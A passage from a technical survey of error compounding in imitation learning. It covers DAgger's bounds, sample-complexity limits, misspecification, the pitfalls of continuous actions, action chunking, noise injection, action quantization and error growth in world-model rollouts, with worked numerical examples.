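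The proof that this works comes from the theory of online learning, which studies repeated decisions whose consequences become known only afterwards. In each round, DAgger's loss is the current policy's error on the states that policy reaches. Training on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best over all earlier rounds combined. For suitable measures of error, such as squared error, the average loss of this strategy over N rounds approaches ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must do as well as the average or better, so its error on its own states is about ε_N or lower. Duisterhof and colleagues give the intuition that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data than the last, so the policy eventually stabilizes.

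### The linear bound

A low error on the learner's own states leads to a different bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Start with a run in which the demonstrator makes every decision, and hand the decisions over to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. When the learner takes over step t, it has already made all the earlier decisions, so the state is one that the learner reaches. If it picks the demonstrator's action, nothing changes. If it picks another, the cost rises by at most u, because the demonstrator still makes all the later decisions. Adding up the H changes gives

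J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uHε

where ε is now the average error on the learner's own states.

If the driver needs three steps to steer back to the middle of the road, and each costs 1, then u = 3. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 0.3, while the expected cost in the ditch example is about 5. With H = 1000, the bound is 3 and the expected cost in the ditch example is about 368. Recovery can also be gradual. If the demonstrator removes a third of the remaining damage at every step, the total cost of one slip is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …, which never exceeds 3, however long the run is.

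The comparison assumes an error of 0.001 in both cases, but the two errors are averages over different states. The learner's own states include those that follow its mistakes, which may be harder to handle. If the average error on the learner's states is 0.01, the linear bound rises from 0.3 to 3. DAgger guarantees only an error close to ε_N, the lowest that any policy in the learner's class could have achieved on the collected states. If no policy in the class matches the demonstrator (misspecification), ε_N can stay well above zero however many labels the demonstrator provides.

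After a finite number of rounds, the bound also has an extra term. With a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²H² rounds, times a logarithm of the allowed failure probability, to keep that term from growing with H. For u = 3 and H = 100, u²H² is 90,000. The term may still exceed 0.3 after that many rounds, but more rounds shrink it.

### Feedback in practice

Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds in their experiments. One used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner was a simple linear rule that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and showed little about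 how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so the learner could always recover from a fall.

The second experiment used Super Mario Bros. The demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate exactly what each action would do. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned player had no examples of standing right beside one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations from the planner did not help. With DAgger, the player reached those positions during training, the planner labeled them with the action it would take, and the player learned to get out. It traveled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

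The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A program that ignored the previous letter reached 82%. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong guess changed the input only slightly.

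Developers still use the method to train robots. *InfraVLA* (2026) trains a robot that navigates with help from fixed cameras around it. It uses HG-DAgger, a variant in which a supervisor takes control instead of labelling every state. The policy runs until it strays more than a set distance from the demonstrated path. The supervisor takes over at a random point in the drift that led there and steers back to the path. Only the return goes into the training data.

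Correcting covariate shift does not fix every fault in an imitator. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* examines why robots often perform better if they carry out several planned actions before looking at the scene again. Compounding error is a possible reason, since a robot that looks less often has fewer chances to react badly to an unfamiliar view. If it were the main reason, training on recovery data should make frequent looking the better choice. Three rounds of such training with HG-DAgger had only a slight effect in that direction when the demonstrator's actions depended on the current state alone, and no significant effect when they also depended on what had happened before. The bounds above assume a demonstrator who responds only to the current state. Compounding errors did play a significant role with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations.

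### Recoverability

The linear bound is useful only if u is small. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may take a wrong step equally often, but the walker on the field can correct it with the next step, while the one on the ridge may fall. The field is recoverable, meaning that the demonstrator can take over after any single wrong action and limit the extra cost to a small u. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as H, and the bound uHε becomes εH² again. In the ditch example, the bound returns to 10, even if the learner's error on its own states is 0.001.

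Recoverability depends on the demonstrator as well as the environment. A driver who has never learned to control a skid cannot provide useful labels for a skidding car, so u is large even though a better driver could have recovered. Collecting the data can also be dangerous, because DAgger gets labels for bad states by letting an imperfect policy reach them. Pomerleau's shifted images avoided this danger because the van never had to leave its lane.

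A single value of u can also be too pessimistic, because it has to cover the worst slip that the learner could make. The argument that gave the linear bound also allows each slip to have its own cost. Suppose that 99 slips in 100 cost 3 and the other one costs 100. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the learner makes 0.1 slips per run on average, and their expected cost is

0.1 × (0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 100) ≈ 0.4

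The bound with u = 100 would allow 10. The rare slip accounts for a quarter of the expected cost, so a developer could make the overall error rate much lower without reducing the mistakes that matter most. If an AI agent can delete the only copy of a database, the developer needs separate evidence of its error rate on that decision.

### How many demonstrations a learner needs

The bounds so far take ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how small the loss can be after N demonstrations, whatever method the learner uses. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the right action in a state can change from step to step. They count rewards between 0 and 1 instead of costs, so the loss is the reward the learner misses.

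For a deterministic demonstrator, behaviour cloning can copy the action exactly in any state that appears in the recordings at the same step, so all its errors come from states that do not. If the demonstrator reaches a state at a given step with probability p, the chance that N recordings all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Its expected contribution to the error is therefore at most p(1 − p)^N. This is small for common states, which the recordings rarely miss, and for very rare ones, which hardly matter. It never exceeds 4/(9N), so summing over all the states gives

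expected ε ≤ 4|S|/(9N)

Ross and Bagnell's bound then limits the expected loss to a constant times |S|H²/N. For a task with 1,000 states and 100 steps, guaranteeing an expected ε of 0.001 this way takes about 444,000 demonstrations, and the loss could still be as high as 10. If the demonstrator acts at random, the rate is the same apart from a factor of log N.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in the worst case. Their proof uses a task with one bad state, which gives no reward and has no exit. In every other state, the demonstrator's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to the bad state. Most states are so rare that, at any given step, N recordings miss each of them with probability above one third. The learner can only guess in states the recordings missed, so its chance of entering the bad state at each step is of order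 |S|/N, and the loss is of order |S|H²/N.

Ross and Bagnell had already shown that their bound is tight, but in a weaker sense. Their example shows that a policy with error ε can incur quadratic loss. It doesn't show that learners must make such errors, because a learner that has seen a single demonstration of that task makes no mistakes.

In the worst case, neither DAgger nor any other method of querying the demonstrator improves on behaviour cloning, because the same limit applies. Suppose the learner acts in N runs and can ask, in every state it reaches, what the demonstrator would do. If it ignores the advice, it falls into the bad state and learns nothing more in that run. It learns most by following the advice every time, which produces an ordinary set of N demonstrations.

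Assuming that the right action may change from step to step makes this limit stricter. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) also studies demonstrators who choose actions by a linear rule with d adjustable weights. If the rule can differ at every step, the loss of behaviour cloning is of order dH²/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If one rule applies throughout, a suitable learner achieves dH/N, because each demonstration then supplies H examples of the same rule instead of one example of each of H rules. A given error still adds as much loss as before, but the learner makes fewer errors. The next section discusses the linear bound that Foster and colleagues proved for behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss.

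### Knowing how the world responds

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better without asking for help. In their 2020 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues gave it the exact probability of every next state, as a perfect simulator would, but still no rewards. Their method, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings into two halves and copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states it does not know the demonstrator's action. The second half does show, however, where the demonstrator tends to go in runs that pass through such states. The learner can calculate where each of its own possible policies would lead, and it chooses one whose visits match. Its loss is at most of order

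min{ H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N }

The second expression is smaller when N is greater than |S|H. It improves on |S|H²/N by a factor of 10 for a hundred-step task and about 32 for a thousand-step task.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains the improvement through the union bound. If the learner doesn't know the transitions, the chance that it has made a mistake by step t can grow to about t|S|/N, and each of these mistakes can still be reducing its reward at step t. To reduce the loss, the learner must get back on course after a mistake. If it is driving a car that has left the road, for example, it can plan a way back only if it knows how the car will respond to the steering.

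The 2020 paper left a gap, because its lower limit for known transitions was only |S|H/N. The 2021 paper settled how the loss depends on the horizon by showing that, with three or more states, no method can avoid a loss of order H^(3/2)/N in the worst case. With only two states, the rate falls to H/N, apart from logarithms. The loss can be lower still if the demonstrator is known to act optimally for the true rewards. In that case, for tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, it is of order 1/N, apart from logarithms, and does not depend on H. If the transition probabilities are unknown, knowing that the demonstrator is optimal does not improve the worst case.

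In practice, developers usually have an approximate world model instead of exact probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues note that MIMIC-MD still works with an approximate model, but any error in the learner's calculated visits adds to the loss. Small errors in the transition probabilities can make this added loss grow with H², by the argument behind the simulation lemma.

### How the limits fit DAgger's linear bound

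The limit on querying is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because in the task that proves the limit a slip cannot be undone. There u is about H, so DAgger's bound, normally linear in H, becomes quadratic. The second 2021 paper, on the value of interaction, examined what changes if the demonstrator can recover from any slip while losing at most u. A learner that queries the demonstrator during N runs can then reach an expected error of order |S|/N on the states it visits, which gives a loss of order u|S|H/N. No method of querying can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

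A learner with only recordings gains nothing from recoverability in the worst case. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues added one action that leads out of the bad state. The demonstrator knows which action it is, so it would now lose at most 1 from a slip. But the demonstrator never enters the bad state, so no recording shows that action being used there. With at least H actions to choose from, the learner has a substantial chance of never finding the right one, and the loss is again of order |S|H²/N.

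The table compares the rates for H = 100, u = 3 and x = |S|/N = 0.001. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the relative sizes matter.

| What the learner has | Can the demonstrator recover from a slip? | Worst-case rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | No | xH² | 10 |
| Recordings | Yes | xH² | 10 |
| Queries | No | xH² | 10 |
| Queries | Yes | uxH | 0.3 |
| Recordings and exact transition probabilities | Either | xH^(3/2) | 1 |

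These rates all depend on a count of separate states, so they do not carry over to robots with continuous positions and actions.

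## When compounding disappears and when it becomes exponential

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning takes the per-step error as given. It doesn't specify how large that error will be after training, or whether the mistakes are spread over many runs or concentrated in a few. Depending on these two factors, the total loss may not grow with the horizon at all. With continuous actions, however, it can grow exponentially.

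### Counting runs instead of steps

Suppose again that ε = 0.001 and H = 100, so the learner disagrees with the demonstrator 0.1 times per run on average. The disagreements might be scattered, with one in 10% of runs and none in the rest, or bunched, with one at every step in 0.1% of runs. If one disagreement can ruin a run worth 100, scattered disagreements can lower the average value of a run by 10, but bunched ones can lower it by only 0.1.

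Let q be the share of runs that contain any disagreement, and let R be the highest total reward a run can earn. The loss is then at most Rq. The value of q is the same whether we measure it on the demonstrator's runs or the learner's, because the two are in the same states until they first disagree. Covariate shift therefore adds nothing to this bound.

To see how large q can be after training, suppose that the learner chooses from a finite class Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. It picks any policy that matches all n recorded runs. A policy that disagrees somewhere in a share q of runs matches all the recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). By the union bound, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−qn). Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability δ gives

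q = log(|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon does not appear, because each recording tests a policy once, however long the recording is.

Foster and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers policies that choose actions at random. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded steps. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising this loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

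The result uses the Hellinger distance D between two distributions P and Q of whole runs:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

D² ranges from 0 to 2. If the demonstrator's policy is in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's runs and the demonstrator's satisfy

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

The square matters. A coin that always lands heads and one that does so 99.9% of the time are 0.001 apart in total variation distance, and D² is also about 0.001. A fair coin and one that lands heads 50.1% of the time are equally far apart in total variation, but D² is only about 0.000001. A bound on D² is therefore far more useful when the demonstrator never acts at random. For such a demonstrator, Foster and colleagues proved that

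J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R·D²

where J now stands for expected total reward. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037 and the loss at most 0.015R. If the whole run earns between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.015 at any length. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H, and the limit is 1.5 for a hundred steps and 15 for a thousand.

The quadratic bound still holds. The older argument bounds ε by about log(|Π|/δ)/n and then multiplies by RH, and Foster and colleagues point out that neither step can be improved on its own. But ε only gets that large if the mistakes are bunched in a few runs, and the factor of H is only needed if they are scattered. A learner that controls q directly cannot have both an ε that large and the factor of H, because if its mistakes are scattered, its per-step error must shrink as the horizon grows. If we know only that ε = 0.001,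 the bound is still εH².

### What the result requires

For the loss not to grow with the horizon H, neither the limit on total reward nor log |Π| can grow with H. If the limit on total reward grows, the loss grows in proportion to it. The logarithm stays fixed if the same rule, or the same set of network weights, applies at every step. If the rule can differ at each step, log |Π| is proportional to H, and with rewards at every step the loss is again quadratic in H, as in the worst case of Rajaraman and colleagues.

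For large networks, the bound shows how losses grow but doesn't give a useful estimate of their actual size. A network with a million 16-bit weights has a log |Π| of about 11 million, so 8R·log(|Π|/δ)/n falls below R only after about 89 million demonstrations.

Demonstrators who choose at random are harder to copy. The learner's loss then shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If rewards come at every one of H steps, the learner may need on the order of H² demonstrations to do well, even with only two candidate policies. It needs only on the order of H if no single action, better or worse than the demonstrator's usual choice, changes the expected total reward by more than a constant.

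Feedback from the demonstrator, which DAgger relies on, helps less than one might expect. Foster and colleagues built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where the demonstrator can recover from any mistake while losing at most 1. Every method still loses at least order H/n, whether or not it can ask the demonstrator questions. Asking can help for other reasons. In a two-step task, for example, the demonstrator's first action may follow a very complicated random rule while the right response to any first action is simple. A learner that has only recordings must learn the complicated rule, but one that can ask questions can ignore it and learn to correct the result at the second step.

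In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the demonstrator's network architecture, so that a perfect copy was possible, and scaled the rewards so that the total did not grow with task length. The loss did not rise with task length in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and it fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. It did rise in a language task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. In that task, representing the demonstrator also took a more complex network as length increased, as judged by the size of its weights, so log |Π| was probably not constant.

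### When no policy in the class is right

The condition most likely to fail is that the class contains the demonstrator's policy. For example, a small language model trained to copy a large one may be unable to match it, and a robot may lack information that its demonstrator had.

Suppose a demonstrator always turns left, except in one run in 1,000, where it always turns right. These unusual runs look different from the start. The learner can choose between policy A, which copies ordinary runs perfectly but flips a coin at every step of the unusual ones, and policy B, which picks the wrong direction with probability 0.0005 at every step of every run. Both have an average per-step error of 0.0005. Their average logarithmic losses are 0.00069 per step for A and 0.00050 for B, so training selects B no matter how much data there is. Yet A makes mistakes in at most 0.1% of runs, while B makes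 at least one mistake in 4.9% of hundred-step runs and 39% of thousand-step runs.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured this effect with an approximation factor, C. A method has factor C if its result satisfies

D²(learner, demonstrator) ≤ C · (smallest D² in the class) + statistical error

where the statistical error vanishes as the data grow. They treat text generation as a form of imitation, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training on next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss is then behaviour cloning. When the total reward is between 0 and 1, the loss from misspecification is at most of order √C times the smallest D in the class.

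For the logarithmic loss, C is at least of order H, even for models that never assign extremely low probabilities. If some candidate models assign near-zero probability to things the demonstrator does, C can be infinite, because one such event outweighs everything else in the data. Rohatgi and colleagues found practical fixes. One blends the demonstrator's probabilities into the training objective, which is possible when a developer trains a small model to copy a large one. Another trains several models on separate parts of the data and selects among them. Together, such fixes bring C down to order H, up to logarithmic factors.

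Changing the loss function cannot lower C much. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that C is at least of order H for any method that adds up separate losses for each step, including forward training, the forerunner of DAgger. The proof assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly up to the current step, so more data would not help. However, it relies on a task in which the smallest D² in the class is 2^(−H). For a hundred steps, that is below 10⁻³⁰, which is still harmless when multiplied by a hundred. The lower bound for the logarithmic loss does not depend on such tiny values, as the example with policies A and B suggests.

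A method that judges whole runs can avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapted from statistics, compares each candidate policy with every rival. For each recorded run, it computes the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the whole sequence of actions, and converts this into a score between −1 and 1. It then selects the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. Because the score is bounded, an unusual run counts at most once, whereas the logarithmic loss counts it at every step. In the example, the ρ-estimator prefers policy A for both hundred-step and thousand-step runs. In general, its C is a constant that does not depend on H.

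The drawback is that this method is hard to compute. The score does not split into separate steps, and the search has to find the best candidate and its strongest rival at the same time. Rohatgi and colleagues asked whether any fast algorithm could do as well for a simple kind of language model, in which the probability of each token depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. They assumed that learning parity with noise, a problem on which some cryptography relies, is hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of e^((log H)^(1−c)) for any constant c above zero. These factors grow more slowly than any fixed power of H, so a factor such as √H remains possible. The hardness result does not apply if the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities.

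More computation gives a partial improvement. When only two tokens are possible, an algorithm can cut a sequence of H tokens into blocks of K tokens, fit each block with a version of the ρ-estimator, and reach a factor of order H/K. For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial, though it rises steeply with K. Blocks of length H^(1/3) give a factor of order H^(2/3), or about 100 instead of 1,000 for a thousand tokens, but the running time grows almost exponentially in H^(2/3).

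Experiments also suggest that misspecification is a cause of compounding. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), learners with a partial view of a simulated task copied a demonstrator that saw everything. Their loss grew strongly with the horizon under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the demonstrator. This comparison spans two studies, but the difference is what we would expect if lacking a matching policy did more harm than lacking data.

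Faults in the demonstrations can be even worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, if the demonstrator is noisy, the worst-case difficulty of learning from recordings alone grows exponentially with the horizon, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

### Why continuous actions are different

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If a driver turns the wheel by 3.00 degrees and the copy turns it by 3.01, the copy is nearly perfect, but an error rate that counts any difference as an error would be 100%. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner generally cannot avoid this problem. From n examples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, it can get within about 1/n of the right value almost everywhere, but it should not be expected to match that value exactly anywhere.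 Then q is 1 and D² is 2, their largest possible values, and the bounds that rule out growth are useless. The error therefore has to be measured as a distance between actions, and the result depends on how the system responds to small differences.

Simchowitz and colleagues began with systems that seem very forgiving. Compare two runs, one with states x and actions u and the other with states x′ and actions u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

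‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖, for k = 1 to t

The assumption is that any disturbance to the state or to an action fades exponentially, both when the system runs on its own and when the demonstrator controls it.

Even so, an imitator's error can grow. The imitator's next action depends on the state, so an error in the state leads to an error in the action, which disturbs the state again. Stability limits the effect of each wrong action, but the action errors can still keep growing. If the system were also stable with the imitator in control, the extra cost would be at most a constant times the summed action error, at any horizon. A learner that does not know how the system responds cannot ensure this second kind of stability.

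### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof builds on two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite reactions. With convenient numbers, the state has coordinates x and y, and the actions u and v push on them directly:

| | Next x | Next y | Demonstrator's u | Demonstrator's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.75x + v | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.75x |
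| System 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + u | v | 0.875x − 0.75y | 0 |

Each demonstrator brings its system to rest in one step. Both systems also come to rest if nobody acts. In system 1, a positive x pushes y down, and the negative y then pulls x back.

Suppose that x is zero throughout the recordings. Both demonstrators then choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, so the learner's data is the same for either system. The learner copies u = −0.75y, but the recordings don't determine how it should react when x is not zero. If it reacts by adding ax, then u = ax − 0.75y, and the terms in y cancel, including the one that kept system 1 stable. Each step now multiplies an error in x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125,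 multiplies the size of the error by about 1.19 per step in either system, or by about 29 million over a hundred steps.

The first small error comes from another part of the task. Half the runs start in a region where the right action is a complicated smooth function of the state. The demonstrator uses this function and lands exactly on x = 0, but the learner has only approximated it from n examples, so it lands a small distance away.

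In the full theorem, the extra cost is at least of order 1.05^H times the best achievable error on recordings, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator's policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The bound applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, even one that knows the cost function, as long as its policy reacts smoothly to the current state and any randomness in its actions does not depend on the state. If the system is unstable without the demonstrator, the factor is 2^H and the bound requires no restriction on the policy. An error of 0.001 can then reach order 1 in about ten steps.

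Some unusual policies can avoid exponential compounding in the stable systems. In a simpler version with one coordinate, the next state is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where ρ is now above 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must be right. Its action depends on the step number as well as the current state.

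Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on their hard example. During ordinary behaviour cloning, the policy's error on held-out recordings fell while its performance when run got worse. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system damps disturbances that do not depend on its state. A developer who looked only at the held-out error would have chosen the wrong version.

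These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the exponential factor disappears if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough to show the right reactions in every direction. If the demonstrator also stabilises the system, the loss in performance is then at most of order H times the summed action error, plus a term for thinly covered regions.

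### Looking less often

Action chunking, the practice of carrying out several planned actions before looking again, can prevent errors from growing exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* explains that a stable system shrinks errors while the robot is not reacting to them. Suppose that errors shrink by 10% per step during this time, and that each new look can triple whatever error is left. After eleven steps without looking, 31% of the original error remains, and tripling it gives 94%, so the error shrinks from one chunk to the next. With chunks of ten steps, it could grow by about 5% per chunk.

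In the theorem, the required chunk length depends only on the logarithm of such constants. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error over the whole run is at most a constant times the summed squared error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. The theorem also requires each chunk to be a plan that would stabilise some system, though not necessarily the real one. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action does not help, because the robot still reacts at every step.

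The experiments fit this account. In a simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame, with 100 demonstrations, the number of actions the robot carried out between observations affected success more than the number it predicted, and slightly longer chunks helped greatly. The robot's actions were target positions, which a fast low-level controller tracked, so errors faded without further decisions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

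*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier state. The two performed about equally well, so having fewer decision points cannot fully explain why chunking works. In the paper's theory, the error of a policy that uses only the current state can grow as 2^H over H steps, while chunking or delay by k steps reduces the growth to order (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, that is about 26 billion instead of 10³⁰. The growth is still exponential, so delay alone gives no useful guarantee over long horizons.

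*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports how fast small errors grew or shrank from individual states in chunked imitation systems. Few states were clearly stable. Where the researchers could determine the rate, errors often grew, and the rate varied with the state and the number of steps over which they measured it. A developer therefore can't assume that a robot meets the condition in the chunking theorem, and a single measured rate isn't enough to show whether it does. For policies that are supposed to react to what they see, the paper recommends explicit training in recovering from deviations.

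### Demonstrating with disturbances

If the system is unstable without the demonstrator, no method that uses only ordinary recordings can rule out exponential growth, so the data have to change. The paper on chunking and exploratory data also studies noise injection. The experimenters add a small random disturbance to the demonstrator's chosen action before the system carries it out, but they record the action the demonstrator intended. The next recorded action then shows how the demonstrator corrects the disturbance. Unlike DAgger, noise injection needs only one round of data collection and never puts an unfinished policy in control.

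Random noise is useful here because the system amplifies it in the same directions as the imitator's errors. The data are therefore most plentiful in the directions where errors grow fastest. There are few data in directions where disturbances barely spread, but errors there do little harm.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator stabilises the system and that policies and dynamics are smooth. If noise of size σ is added to half the runs and the other half are left clean, the squared error over a run of H steps is at most of order H/σ² times the summed squared error on the mixed data. For a fixed per-step error, that sum grows with H, so the squared error over a run can still grow quadratically. Under a further condition on how the errors are distributed, the extra factor of H disappears once the error on the mixed data is small enough.

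The clean runs are necessary because the disturbances also shift the average path, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs may never learn the undisturbed path exactly.

On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger and another method that repeatedly adapts the data to the learner. Larger amounts of noise improved the results, within limits, but recording the noisy actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them ruined the results. Noise may be unsuitable for very delicate tasks, and it helps only with errors small enough for the demonstrator to correct.

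### Rounding actions to a short list

Many robot models turn each continuous action into one of a finite number of tokens, so that a network designed for text can predict it. The learner can then match the demonstrator's token exactly, and the logarithmic loss works again. But the robot carries out a rounded action, and more data cannot remove the rounding error.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed when this error stays under control. Let ε_q be the average distance between the demonstrator's action and its rounded version. For a demonstrator who acts partly at random in a stable system, the loss is at most of order

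H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²ε_q

The policies must also be smooth, meaning that the total variation distance between a policy's action distributions in two states is at most proportional to the distance between the states. A small deviation then only slightly raises the chance that the policy takes a different action than it would have on the demonstrator's path, instead of changing every later action by a growing amount. This smoothness prevents exponential growth even without rounding, so the result of Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the kind of policy as well as on the continuous actions.

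A deterministic policy that varies with the state cannot have this property, since even a tiny change in the state can change its action. For such policies, Cao and Xie use a weaker condition that ignores small differences between actions. Rounding actions to a regular grid can satisfy that condition, because it never moves an action by more than a fixed distance.

Systems that learn how to round don't have this guarantee. Their average rounding error on the demonstrator's actions can be small even if they assign a neighbouring action to a distant token. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system with a smooth demonstrator in which the average rounding error can be as small as desired while the loss remains a constant fraction of H. They therefore recommend regular grids, especially for deterministic demonstrators.

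They also proposed a way to reduce the rounding term from H²ε_q to Hε_q without requiring smooth policies. The learner trains a world model alongside the policy, runs the policy inside the model from the real starting state, and carries out the resulting actions without looking at the real state again. As in chunking, a stable system damps the differences. Linear growth is the best possible for the rounding term, since every method loses at least order Hε_q in the worst case. But the learner has to fit a world model that is accurate for whole runs, which may get harder as H grows.

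The table compares these growth laws. "Summed error" is the action error added up over all the steps of a demonstration, so it already grows in proportion to H when the per-step error is fixed.

| Setting | Deciding assumption | Growth law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with a given per-step error ε | One slip may ruin the rest of the run | εH² | Ross and Bagnell |
| Logarithmic loss, n demonstrations | Deterministic demonstrator in the class, one rule for all steps | No growth if total reward is fixed; H if every step has a reward | Foster and colleagues |
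| Logarithmic loss, n demonstrations | As above, but a separate rule for each step | H if total reward is fixed; H² if every step has a reward | Foster and colleagues |
| Sum of per-step losses | No matching policy in the class | At least order H times the smallest D² | Rohatgi and colleagues |
| ρ-estimator | No matching policy in the class | Constant times the smallest D² | Rohatgi and colleagues |
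| Recordings only | Noisy demonstrator | Exponential in the worst case | *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* |
| Continuous actions, stable system | Smooth policy that reacts to the current state | At least order 1.05^H times the error on recordings, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, recordings only | System may be unstable without the demonstrator | At least order 2^H times the error on recordings, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
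| Action chunking | System stable without feedback, chunks long enough | Constant times the summed squared error | *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* |
| Noise injection | Demonstrator stabilises a smooth system | Order H times the summed squared error | *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* |
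| Rounded actions | Stable system, smooth random policies | H²ε_q from rounding | Cao and Xie |
| Rounded actions and a learned world model | Stable system, both targets in their classes | Hε_q from rounding | Cao and Xie |

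## What happens when a model is fed its own output

Errors can grow exponentially in world models, as they can in imitators with continuous actions, because a small error in the state can become a larger one at the next step. The theorems put an upper bound on this growth. Researchers have also measured it in rollouts of learned world models and in language models, which choose each new token based partly on the ones they have already written. Measured errors usually grow much more slowly than the worst case allows, but the rate differs greatly between systems.

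### How much one step stretches an error

The simulation lemma uses total variation distance, which doesn't measure how far apart two predictions are. Suppose an object jumps 10 millimetres to the left or right at random, and a model predicts jumps of 11 millimetres. The two sets of possible positions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted jumps of a kilometre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 1 millimetre.

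Let ε be the largest one-step Wasserstein error in any state under any action, and let L again be the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states (the Lipschitz constant). For a fixed sequence of H actions, Asadi and colleagues proved that the error at the end of a rollout is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is εH. The table gives the bound for ε = 1 millimetre.

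| L | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 0.99 | 63 mm | 100 mm |
| 1 | 100 mm | 1 m |
| 1.01 | 170 mm | 2.1 km |
| 1.1 | 138 m | about 10³⁹ m |

If L is below 1, each step shrinks the old errors while adding a new one, and the total levels off at ε/(1 − L). If L is 1, the errors simply add. If L is above 1, the old errors grow at every step and soon outweigh the new ones. If the bound were exact, a hundred-step test could hardly distinguish L = 0.99 from L = 1.01, but after a thousand steps the total errors would differ by a factor of about 20,000.

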